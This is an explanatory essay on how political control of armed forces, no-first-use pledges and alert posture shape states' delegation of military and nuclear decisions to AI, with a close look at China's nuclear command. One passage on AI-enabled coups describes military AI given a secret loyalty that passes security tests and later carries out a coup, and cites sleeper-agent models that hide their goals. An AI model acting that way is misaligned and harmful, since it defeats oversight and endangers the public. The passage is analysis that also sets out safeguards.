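# How centralized political control shapes willingness to delegate military decisions to AI

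## Political control of armed forces and delegation to machines

Political control of the armed forces means the rules and institutions through which a country's leaders decide when soldiers may use force and who may order it. No leader can make every such decision in person, so every government delegates, which means letting a subordinate or a machine make all or part of a decision that the leader or commander would otherwise make. Machines have done some of this work for decades, mostly in air defence and nuclear warning systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the range of steps machines could take on, because software can now sort intelligence and recommend targets as well as steer a missile.

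Governments differ in ways that might affect how many military decisions they delegate to AI. They vary in how much discretion leaders give commanders over the use of force, whether they pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and whether they keep missiles ready to launch within minutes or keep warheads in storage. China has an unusual combination of these features: the Communist Party commands the army directly, the government pledges no first use, and its missile forces may be moving toward being able to launch more quickly.

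### The steps of a decision to fire

A decision to fire can be divided into seven steps, and a machine can take over any of them while people keep the rest. Two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, illustrate this. Both find aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors to them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the functions that crews of each system can perform by hand or leave to the computer. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) gives a nuclear example for the step of sending orders.

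| Step | Question it settles | A machine doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | Patriot's radar picks up an object and tracks it |
| Identify | What is it, and whose? | Patriot labels the track friend, unknown or hostile from its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio query |
| Assess | How dangerous is it? | Patriot ranks the threatening targets |
| Propose | What could the crew do? | Aegis prompts the crew to engage a target by hand |
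| Authorize | May the weapon fire? | Patriot in automatic mode fires unless an operator halts it |
| Transmit | Does the order reach the weapon? | Communication rockets beam launch codes down to missile silos |
| Execute | Does the weapon reach its target? | The interceptor manoeuvres to the target |

Nuclear decisions follow the same chain but involve far more machinery. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The US system collects information on threats, passes it to the president with advice on possible responses, carries the president's choice to the forces and controls their targeting, according to the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes one estimate that 250 separate ground, space and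 airborne systems are involved.

When only the president may authorize a launch, a human makes the decision but relies on machines for the information behind it. Satellites and radars detect the attack, software classifies it and estimates where the missiles will land, and an officer reads the result to the president from a screen. If the classification is wrong, the president has almost no independent way to check it. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the problem extends beyond the nuclear system itself. An AI tool in an ordinary intelligence office can influence an assessment that later feeds into nuclear advice, and the leaders who receive the advice may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan thinks automatic launch is the easier danger to rule out because everyone can see it.

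The kind of software also matters. Most automation in weapons and warning systems has so far relied on "if this, then that" rules that engineers wrote by hand. Horowitz and colleagues observe that such systems work well in predictable settings but badly in situations the engineers did not foresee. Machine learning instead finds patterns in data, and there is very little data on nuclear crises. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, list this shortage among the common worries about AI in nuclear command, along with the difficulty of tracing how a model reached its conclusion.

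With a human in the loop, a person must approve each of the machine's actions; with a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop the machine; and with humans out of the loop, no person can intervene in time. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot can run in either of the first two ways. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator objects. Such modes are old, and *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis, Patriot, the Phalanx ship-defence gun and Harpy-class loitering munitions among weapons that can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

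The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" are imprecise. An operator with only two seconds to press a stop button is formally on the loop but in practice out of it. Governments also use such terms differently. Su and colleagues find that one state may equate "human control" with a human in the loop and another with a human on the loop. The phrases also mostly concern the authorize step, and do not specify whether a person or a machine identified the target.

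### Always, never and who holds the authority

Leaders want nuclear weapons to always fire when ordered and never fire otherwise, but these goals conflict. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, treats this "always/never dilemma" as the basic problem that every nuclear state has to solve in its own way. Measures to prevent unauthorized use are called negative control. They include coded locks on warheads (permissive action links) and storing warheads apart from their missiles. Positive control consists of measures to ensure that the weapons fire when ordered, such as communications that survive an attack.

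Official American usage is looser. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* uses "positive control" to cover both halves of the dilemma, and the Department of Energy's *Use Control* also combines timely authorized use with the prevention of unauthorized use. It is therefore worth checking which sense of "positive control" an official promise refers to.

Preventing the unauthorized use of weapons tends to conflict with ensuring that they can be used when needed. A coded lock that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal officer whose superiors died before they could send the code.

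Under pre-delegation, leaders give subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower did this in 1957 for cases where time and circumstances would not permit a decision by the president. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, set out three arguments for it. An enemy who kills the leadership or cuts its communications still faces retaliation, leaders can make the instructions as narrow as they like, and the arrangement costs very little compared with communications built to survive an attack.

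One argument against pre-delegation is that, to work when all contact is lost, it must give a subordinate commander everything needed to issue a valid order. That commander could then also issue an invalid one, and nobody further down the chain could tell the difference. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third demand alongside "always" and "never", and they conclude that pre-delegation achieves "always" by weakening the other two. They find it easier to defend for defensive weapons, where the time to act is very short and a mistake may do less harm. Much the same reasoning applies to machines, and the American armed forces have long accepted automatic fire in air and missile defence.

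Arceneaux classifies states by when subordinates gain the ability to use the weapon, rather than by whether leaders delegate at all, because someone other than the leader must eventually deliver it. Under "delegative" control, subordinates have this ability in peacetime. Under "conditional" control they receive it early in a crisis, and under "assertive" control only late in one. Leaders usually adopt assertive control because they distrust their own military. Arceneaux judges it the safest arrangement in a crisis, though it increases the risk that an enemy's first strike will leave the state unable to retaliate.

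A state with centralized political control can also delegate to a machine. Like a commander with pre-delegated authority, the machine acts on conditions set in advance. It has no ambitions of its own and cannot join a coup, but it also cannot recognize when a situation differs from the one its designers had in mind. A leader who distrusts the generals could find these traits attractive or alarming.

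### No first use, alert posture and the time to decide

A no-first-use pledge commits a state to using nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. Alert posture is how close to firing a state keeps its weapons, in peacetime and in a crisis. These are separate choices, though people often conflate them because a state that will never strike first seems to have no need for haste. A state can pledge no first use and still plan to launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors report an incoming attack but before the attack lands. It would then be replying to an attack that it believed was on its way.

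India has a no-first-use policy, yet Su and colleagues report that some analysts see it building the means to launch on warning, partly by storing its Agni missiles in canisters that allow crews to attach the warheads in advance. The United States can launch on warning and has made no such pledge. American officials prefer to call this option "launch under attack", because several independent sensors would have to confirm the warning. Su and colleagues consider that name misleading, since American missiles would leave before any enemy warhead exploded.

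If a government launches on warning, keeping its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first depends on the accuracy of its sensors. If they give a false alarm, as Soviet satellites did in 1983, the government could break its pledge while believing it was keeping it.

Long-range missiles from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Within that time, people and machines have to identify and assess the attack, tell the president, receive a decision and launch American missiles. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. The other steps would take up at least two thirds of a 30-minute flight, and faster software could shorten them. The time saved could give the president longer to decide, as advocates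 of AI in early warning hope, or it could be used up by a plan that assumes an even faster launch.

The alternative is to ride out the attack, confirm what has happened and retaliate with whatever remains. Leaders then don't have to decide before the missiles land. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, this approach gives leaders more time to understand events and lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, but it means accepting the catastrophe of nuclear explosions on home soil. It also requires a second-strike capability, which means that enough weapons and enough of the command system must survive a nuclear attack to retaliate. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, writes that the United States developed the ability to respond while under attack because a first strike might destroy most of its forces, its command system and even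 the president. He nonetheless argues that an option to delay the response would make everyone safer.

### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

Giving a person the final say helps only if that person is able and willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight-simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed problems that it failed to flag. They also trusted the aid over their own judgment when their training suggested that the aircraft was in danger. Repetition can also make approval automatic. Military Times' *The military’s fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical treatment machine that stopped so often, with such uninformative error messages, that operators restarted it out of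 habit. One operator unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

The best-documented military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) records 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which nine succeeded against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

The first aircraft, a British Tornado, was descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning on 23 March. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The crew queried the track with the coded radio system that distinguishes friend from foe and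 got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

People made that decision within their rules of engagement, but both facts they relied on came from the machine. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado met those criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed without its aircrew knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they had been trained to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

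Accounts of the second case, a US Navy F/A-18 shot down on 2 April, differ on whether anyone knowingly ordered the launch. Horowitz and colleagues state that humans kept the final authority to fire in both shootdowns. According to a US Central Command summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident as their reports agreed, and the centre then ordered the launch. In Hawley's later account, commanders had put launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown so that people could take a second look before the system fired. Faced with a false missile track, the officer at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The two accounts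 are compatible if Central Command treated the order to get ready as an order to fire, which in effect it was. In Hawley's account, though, the officer did not know that the order amounted to a decision to fire.

Credulous operators were only part of the problem. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado named eight contributory factors, several of them unrelated to trust in machines. Hawley traces the rest of the problem to people far from the battery. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but neither the software upgrades nor the training dealt with this properly. Requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, because a human did approve. A second source of information, or practice in spotting false alarms, might have saved it.

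Distrusting the machine does not prevent fatal errors either. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship equipped with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew, under extreme stress, reported a descending military one. They contrast the Navy, which trained its crews to make identifications themselves and to expect equipment to fail, with the Army, which made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot system. Aegis and Patriot could do nearly the same things, but the Army chose to let its system do more on its own.

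If two services of one country can differ in this way, governments with very different politics may too. The records of China, the Soviet Union and Russia, North Korea, India, Pakistan and the United States offer a test of whether leaders who most tightly control the use of force are also the most reluctant to give machines a role in the decision. These leaders might instead keep the authorize step for themselves and delegate the steps around it. A pledge of no first use or a low state of alert might matter more than either tendency.

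## Why tight control can favour people or machines

A leader who lets nobody else order the use of force might refuse to hand decisions to a machine, or might trust it more than the officers it would replace. Scholars have offered four arguments about which reaction is more likely. Each is based on a different motive: the leader's wish for control, distrust of the army, the vulnerability of the country's nuclear forces, or the chance to centralize command. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who ran a Pentagon office on emerging capabilities between 2022 and 2024, has contributed to all four. The arguments rest mostly on reasoning about incentives because, as Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it is too early for much evidence on AI in nuclear systems.

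### Leaders who want the last word

Democratic and autocratic leaders both like to keep the final say on whether a conflict escalates, so that they can still back out. The control argument starts from this point, which Horowitz takes from the political scientist Dan Reiter. In *Untied Hands* (2025), Reiter argues that leaders have more control over escalation than many theories assume. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz compares letting an AI decide on nuclear use to throwing out the steering wheel. If leaders do want to keep this control, a ruler who has spent years stripping rivals of power should be among the last to let a machine authorize an attack.

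The United States, Britain, France and China have all publicly rejected AI decision-making over nuclear weapons, and Horowitz takes this as a sign that the wish for control has prevailed so far. These promises are weak evidence, though, because they are easy to make and governments are unlikely to let foreigners inspect the software in their nuclear command systems. A state could also technically keep its promise while pre-delegating authority to officers or planning to launch on warning, since a human would still decide.

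Sometimes a leader can gain by giving up control. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly tears out the steering wheel forces the other driver to swerve. Horowitz and colleagues consider whether a government could deter a stronger enemy in the same way, by threatening automatic nuclear retaliation. They think the government would struggle to make the threat believable, because it is hard to show an enemy what software will do before a war starts. If the government automated its retaliation but couldn't prove that it had, it would lose the freedom to hold back and gain little deterrence.

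### Rulers who fear their own army

An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove that ruler, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Elected governments face a milder form of it. In Feaver's version, which War on the Rocks summarizes, civilians need a military that can carry out their orders but won't act without them. Dictators have more at stake personally, and many "coup-proof" their forces by promoting officers for loyalty instead of merit, or by setting up several armed organizations to check one another, even though this can make the army worse at fighting foreign enemies.

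A ruler can also fall without a coup if soldiers stand aside during a popular uprising, as Paine (2022) points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*. Competent armies are a particular worry because they often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old one. Paine concludes that a competent army will stay loyal only against radical movements that threaten everyone in the ruling elite.

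According to the distrust argument, machines give leaders an alternative to people they distrust, because machines don't plot or consider how they would fare under the next government. The idea is about a decade old. *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) warned that looking only at the robots of wealthy democracies could miss important trends. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) applied similar reasoning to repression at home. Leaders normally have to reward the people who keep them in power. If machines could monitor and coerce the population cheaply, a leader would need fewer police and militia and could stop buying supporters' loyalty.

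Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, called it "inherently attractive" for autocracies to hand some military decisions to algorithms, because autocracies do not trust their people. Democracies have their own reason to want military AI, which is to put fewer soldiers at risk. The 2026 article uses a fighter squadron to illustrate the problem of distrust. Today a regime has to put pilots into armed aircraft that they could, in theory, turn against it. With uncrewed aircraft, a few loyalists could run large units from a command post that the regime controls.

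The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. An autocrat may fear that soldiers who secretly oppose the regime will disobey an order to launch, and Horowitz thinks this could make autocracies more willing to accept dangerous uses of AI. Horowitz and colleagues had earlier suggested that a government, especially one that feared a coup, might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could keep control of them.

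In these examples, loyal people still give the orders, and the machine replaces the pilots and launch crews who would carry them out. Distrust of soldiers therefore gives a ruler a strong reason to automate the transmit and execute steps but a weaker reason to automate the authorize step, unless the ruler distrusts even the inner circle or expects to die before giving the order.

Replacing people who might refuse an order also has a drawback, because some refusals are useful. In 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite alarm as a malfunction, using the kind of discretion that a suspicious ruler might want to remove.

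The motive may also be weakest when a country is most threatened. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) uses a formal model to show that a stronger foreign threat tends to make officers more loyal, because after a coup they would have to defeat the enemy themselves. If so, rulers should be keenest to replace their officers when the country is fairly safe from attack, which is also when they have the least military need for a fast machine.

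### The people behind the machine

A ruler who replaces officers with AI may still face the guardianship dilemma, because whoever controls the software controls the machines. The threat could then come from the people who build, update and supply the AI.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, examines an extreme version of this danger, in which AI surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. A head of state could use such systems to replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to one person, which takes the distrust argument to its limit. But the head of an AI company could also give the systems a secret loyalty. Military robots could then pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for the company head. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their goals until they can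 act on them. Secret loyalty could also spread easily, because a few compromised AI systems could pass it on to all the systems developed from them, whereas a plotting colonel has to win over other officers one at a time.

The problem can also arise in a more ordinary form, with less advanced AI. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that better computers have historically created more work for people, who had to design applications, build infrastructure and repair faults. Lindsay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on Reagan's missile-defence programme, and who observed that military software became reliable only through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam technicians left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A ruler who replaced unreliable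 officers with AI would thus depend on a new group of people, whose work the ruler might find harder to understand.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier, that auditors search the models, their training data and their code for hidden loyalties, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It designed these safeguards for democracies, and only some would suit an autocrat. Competing suppliers could check one another much as rival armed services do, and a ruler would have good reason to want audits. But a limit on how much military AI one person can direct would deny sole command to a ruler who wants it.

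An autocrat might answer that engineers are fewer than officers, easier to watch and have no troops. But once software runs the weapons, anyone who can change the software controls armed force. The objection limits the distrust argument to rulers who trust their technicians more than their officers, or who believe they can supervise technicians better.

### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

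Horowitz and colleagues mainly argue that governments will accept riskier automation when they fear an enemy could destroy their ability to retaliate. This vulnerability argument puts much less weight on the political system.

Their reasoning depends on two kinds of error in a warning system. A false positive reports an attack that is not happening, and a false negative misses one that is. A government with a second-strike capability can still retaliate after a false negative, but one without it could lose its whole deterrent. A vulnerable government therefore has a reason to accept more false positives in exchange for speed. It might automate its early warning, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft that can stay out for long periods. It might even automate part of the launch procedure, as the Soviet Union reportedly did with its Perimeter system.

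Horowitz names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as countries that might find automation tempting, and expects more caution from states with secure forces, such as the United States. The list could be much longer, because the temptation depends on how secure leaders believe their forces are. In the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz says that Russia and China have worried for decades about an American strike on their leadership. Arguably, only the United States has a reliable second-strike capability. If other nuclear states came to believe this, almost all of them might feel pressure to take risks.

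AI could add to the fear. Drones and image-recognition software might help an enemy track mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow sea passages might help it follow submarines. Horowitz doubts that this would make a disarming strike practical, because the attacker would have to find launchers all over a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. A nervous government might still react to the possibility.

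Fear of a first strike does not by itself lead a government to use AI, because the government can instead pre-delegate authority to officers, launch on warning or build more missiles. Horowitz suggests that larger arsenals could reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. Vulnerability explains why a leader feels pressure to delegate or act quickly, but choosing a machine over a general needs a further explanation, such as distrust of the general.

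This makes the two arguments hard to separate in practice. If a dictator with a small arsenal automated launch procedures, either fear of the army or fear of a first strike could explain the decision. A democracy with vulnerable forces, or an autocracy with very secure ones, would be a better test.

### A centre that sees more

AI can also take decisions away from mid-level commanders while the leader keeps the final decision. Many armies give local commanders discretion because headquarters cannot see the battlefield well enough to direct every unit. Under mission command, which makes this discretion a principle, a superior sets the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. If software combines reports from drones, satellites and units almost as they arrive, headquarters has less need for local judgment.

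The centralization argument builds on Horowitz's observation that authority over nuclear weapons is more centralized when fewer people stand between an autocrat and a launch. A leader could keep the authorization step and use AI to detect targets, propose actions and pass orders directly to the weapons. AI could also provide a check on what officers report. Rulers know that soldiers may have reasons to misrepresent a foreign threat, which is partly why regimes often maintain separate intelligence services.

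One common method of coup-proofing is to have several armed organizations watch one another. A dictator who merged them under one system to centralize control of robotic forces would lose that protection. Horowitz thinks that Leninist states such as China, which tend not to set up rival forces, would be even more inclined to centralize through AI. Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers suggest that distrust could also encourage this.

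This may not work well. Lindsay points out that commercial AI benefits from plentiful data, repeated practice and stable rules, and that war has much less of each. A central system also depends on the honesty of the people who supply its data. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Soviet Union used a computer program in the 1980s to assess the risk of an American attack. Intelligence officers fed it reports that matched their leaders' fears, and the program then reinforced those fears. A leader who relies on such a system may formally make more decisions than before but be less able to question them.

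### Predictions that would separate the arguments

The table sets out the pattern each argument leads one to expect, using the seven steps of a decision to fire.

| Argument | Who should delegate most to machines | Where people should remain | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Leaders who already share authority widely | At the authorize step, above all in tightly controlled states | A tightly controlled state lets AI fire without approval |
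| Distrust | Rulers who fear coups or disobedience | In a small loyal group at the top | Rulers who fear coups keep large human crews when machines could replace them |
| Vulnerability | States that doubt their second-strike capability, whatever their politics | Wherever there is still time for them | States with secure forces automate launch sooner than states with insecure ones |
| Centralization | Leaders who can direct distant forces from one headquarters | At the authorize step, with less discretion for local commanders | Local commanders gain discretion as AI spreads |

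A promise to keep humans in control is consistent with both the control argument and the centralization argument, so it is not evidence for one over the other. How much freedom local commanders keep after a military adopts AI would be more useful evidence. Looking only for machines that fire on their own would miss most of the change that the centralization argument predicts.

### An illustrative calculation

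A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the same leader could reasonably prefer people in one situation and a machine in another. Suppose a warning of a nuclear attack has arrived, and the leader has arranged in advance whether people or a machine will decide on the response. The decision can go wrong if the attack is real and there is no response, or if the warning is false and the weapons fire anyway.

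expected loss = q·m·F + (1 − q)·w·W

Here q is the chance that the attack is real, m is the chance of failing to respond to a real one, and F is the loss from that failure. w is the chance of wrongful use when there is no attack, and W is the loss from it. In this example, q is 0.05, so 19 warnings in 20 are false, and F and W are both 100.

| Who or what decides | m | w | Loss from failing to respond | Loss from wrongful use | Total |
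|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable centre | 0.40 | 0.001 | 2.000 | 0.095 | 2.095 |
| Distrusted officers | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 1.900 | 2.400 |
| Machine | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.950 | 1.200 |
| Trusted officers | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.975 |
| Centre with survivable forces | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.095 | 0.345 |

The vulnerable centre almost never fires by mistake, but an attack has a 40% chance of destroying its ability to respond. If the only alternatives to it are distrusted officers and the machine, the machine gives the smallest loss. Trusted officers would do better than the machine, even though they are twice as likely to fail to respond. Survivable forces do best of all and remove the need to delegate. In this example, the leader needs to delegate because the centre is vulnerable, and the machine is the best choice because the leader distrusts the officers.

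Small changes can reverse the result. If an enemy hacker or a disloyal engineer can subvert the machine and raise w to 0.03, its expected loss becomes 3.10, worse than any other option in the table. The machine has a lower expected loss than the vulnerable centre only while its w is below about 0.019, and a lower expected loss than trusted officers only while its w is below about 0.008.

If the chance that the warning is real (q) falls below about 0.025, the vulnerable centre does better than the machine, because nearly all alarms are then false and avoiding wrongful use matters more. A leader might therefore keep a machine switched off in peacetime and activate it in a crisis. The vulnerable centre also does better if the leader considers wrongful use a little more than twice as bad as failing to retaliate.

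Another option could be AI that only supports the centre. If faster warning and better communications cut the vulnerable centre's m from 0.40 to 0.20 and leave w unchanged, its loss falls to 1.095, slightly below the machine's. But if automation bias also raises the centre's w to 0.003, its loss rises to 1.285, and the machine again has the lower loss.

The formula leaves out the leader's personal interests. A leader who expects a coup would count the risk of losing office or being killed, which is a further reason not to empower distrusted officers. A leader who values control for its own sake would count delegating the decision as a loss even if nothing went wrong. The table also gives distrusted officers the same m as trusted ones, although soldiers who oppose the regime might well refuse a valid order.

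The formula also treats the enemy's behaviour as fixed. An enemy who knows that the centre is vulnerable might be more likely to attack, and a threatening machine might make the enemy either more careful or more inclined to strike first. The formula doesn't cover repeated errors either. One faulty program could make the same mistake at every missile base at once, while human crews might disagree with one another. Even if w is only 0.01 for each false alarm, the chance of at least one wrongful use over ten false alarms is almost 10%.

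Leaders would also have to act on their beliefs about the machine, which may be wrong. In research with Lauren Kahn, Horowitz found that people who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and that those who knew more were less prone to this. Because there is so little data on nuclear crises, engineers would have to estimate the machine's w from simulations. In this example, the machine is a better choice than the vulnerable centre if w is 0.01, as assumed, but a true value of 0.02 would be enough to reverse the choice.

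## China's nuclear forces under no first use and low alert

For decades China resembled the vulnerable centre in that example. Only its top leaders could order retaliation, and Chinese analysts worried that an American first strike could destroy the country's few missiles. Yet there is no sign that its leaders handed the decision to officers or to a machine. They accepted a greater risk of failing to retaliate so that nobody could fire without their permission.

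*Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) reconstructs the system from textbooks for Chinese officers, histories by military insiders and military newspapers. Such sources describe organization and training fairly well but are much less informative about secrets, such as the locks on warheads or what officers are ordered to do if their leaders are dead.

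### The 1964 pledge

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), published the same day, presented the bomb as a defence against American nuclear blackmail. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government also declared that China would never use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances".

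China gave up little by making the pledge, because its early bombers lacked the range to retaliate against the Soviet Union or the United States, and even in 1969 its DF-2 missile could not reach a Soviet city. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Communist Party, created its missile force, the Second Artillery, in 1966 and renamed it the Rocket Force in 2016. According to Cunningham, Chinese experts generally agree that this force could not launch nuclear weapons independently of other units until 1984. Serious work on missile submarines began only in the 1990s, so for a long time China's deterrent consisted almost entirely of land-based missiles.

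The missile force trained for a single nuclear operation, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack on China, so it needed to know that an attack had taken place. In 1974 the PLA began building a system to detect nuclear blasts, and by the late 1980s it had a network of ground stations. The detection methods listed in the PLA's official glossary include picking up seismic waves, electromagnetic pulses and radiation. Unlike early-warning radar, which can only predict an explosion, these methods detect one that has already happened.

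Some outsiders have found the pledge hard to believe because it makes no exceptions. Kristensen, in *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, examined the government's 2008 account of its defence policy and was pleased that the pledge still allowed nuclear use only in response to a nuclear attack. But taken literally, the pledge would forbid China to use nuclear weapons against a conventional invader who threatened the survival of the state. Some Chinese officials also insisted in private that they would regard a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces as a nuclear one. Whether or not leaders would keep the pledge in a desperate war, it could still shape how the force trained and what equipment it bought.

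### Control ahead of survival

In 1967 the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA, issued regulations placing the missile force's development, deployment, movements and operations under its direct control. The rest of the PLA took its orders through regional commands. Today, the Rocket Force's conventional missile brigades can take orders from either a regional command or the Commission, but its nuclear brigades still answer only to the Commission, even when both belong to the same missile base. The party has therefore been willing to delegate some authority over conventional missiles but not over nuclear ones.

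Cunningham's central finding is that China put negative control ahead of positive control. When strict control conflicted with the survival of the missile force, leaders chose strict control. The main evidence is that in peacetime the warheads sit in a central depot, tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province, while the missiles are with their brigades elsewhere. This makes an unauthorized launch very difficult, but it also makes the force less likely to survive a disarming first strike. Cunningham argues that once China had technical locks on its warheads, it no longer needed to store them separately to prevent misuse, yet it continued to do so.

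That argument depends on China's weapons having coded locks, which Cunningham considers likely but cannot confirm. In the 1990s, scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, asked the United States for help with such locks. The United States did not supply them, and Cunningham infers that China developed its own, got help from Russia, or both. If the locks are poor or don't exist, separate storage may have been China's only reliable safeguard. Its leaders would still have put control first, but they would have had no easier way to secure it.

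Outsiders cannot be certain about the storage either. A commentary in The Washington Times (2019) criticized Cunningham for overconfidence because many Chinese missiles sit in sealed canisters and nobody outside can see whether they carry warheads. Kristensen had noted that the evidence for separate storage was less clear for solid-fuel missiles than for older liquid-fuel ones. The commentary also called leaving missiles without warheads a "very grave vulnerability", but this objection is weaker because it assumes that Chinese leaders would put survival first, which Cunningham disputes. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Risks and Realities of China's Nuclear Forces* still describes the storage system as highly centralized and reports that analysts typically believe China keeps most warheads off its missiles, although some brigades may now spend time on higher alert.

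### From the Commission to the launch company

Both raising the alert and firing require approval from the top leaders on the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the head of the party. A launch order would then probably pass through these stages:

1. The Commission's Joint Operations Command Center receives the order and sends it to Rocket Force headquarters in Beijing.
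2. Headquarters passes it to one of six missile bases, each of which commands several brigades.
3. The base passes it to a brigade, which passes it to a battalion.
4. The battalion passes it to a launch company, whose crew fires the missile.

Cunningham presents this route as likely but not certain. The evidence that headquarters can skip levels is firmer. A 2004 textbook for the missile force describes a computerized command system that would let headquarters send an order directly to a brigade, a battalion or even a launch company.

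Chinese texts also describe three stages of alert. In the peacetime stage, the warheads stay apart from the missiles and only the main command posts have staff. In the next stage, units prepare to carry out a launch order, and officers move into reserve and rear command posts. In the highest stage, the units are ready to fire. The depot may send out warheads only after the leadership orders a higher alert, and specialist teams with the missile units probably take charge of them when they arrive.

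According to Kristensen, the 2008 policy paper describes a different set of three stages. In peacetime, China aims its missiles at no country. Under a nuclear threat, the missile force goes on alert and prepares to retaliate, partly to deter the enemy from attacking. After a nuclear attack, the force retaliates. The highest alert in the military texts, when units are ready to fire, would presumably come before the counterattack in the policy paper. If so, there could be a period in a crisis when crews have dispersed the missiles and fitted the warheads but the leaders have not yet decided to fire.

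During that period, separate storage no longer protects against unauthorized use. The remaining safeguards are the second approval, the crews' obedience and whatever locks China has. The policy paper mentions measures to prevent unauthorized and accidental launches. This is official evidence that such safeguards exist, but not that they would work under attack.

China is known to have put its nuclear missiles on alert only once. On 17 October 1969, during a border conflict in which the Soviet Union had made nuclear threats, Marshal Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, put the whole PLA on alert. Historians disagree about how far the alert involved the nuclear force. John Lewis and Xue Litai write that the order explicitly covered it, while Wu Riqiang points out that the force was too weak to threaten a Soviet city. There is little reliable information about what Lin intended. The episode is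 therefore poor evidence of how the present system would perform, and China has never tested that system in a comparable crisis.

### Little reason to automate the launch decision

Waiting for an attack to land removed the main reason to decide very quickly, so a machine that could decide in seconds would have been of little use to Chinese leaders. They could not wait indefinitely, though, if the enemy was still hunting for their surviving launchers.

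China also lacked the equipment to launch on warning. In 2019 it depended mainly on ground-based radars that could not give long warning of an attack, and Cunningham expected it to need about another decade to put a satellite system into operation. For much of this period, leaders could not have relied on the data an automatic launch system would have needed, so the absence of such a system does not prove that they considered one and rejected it.

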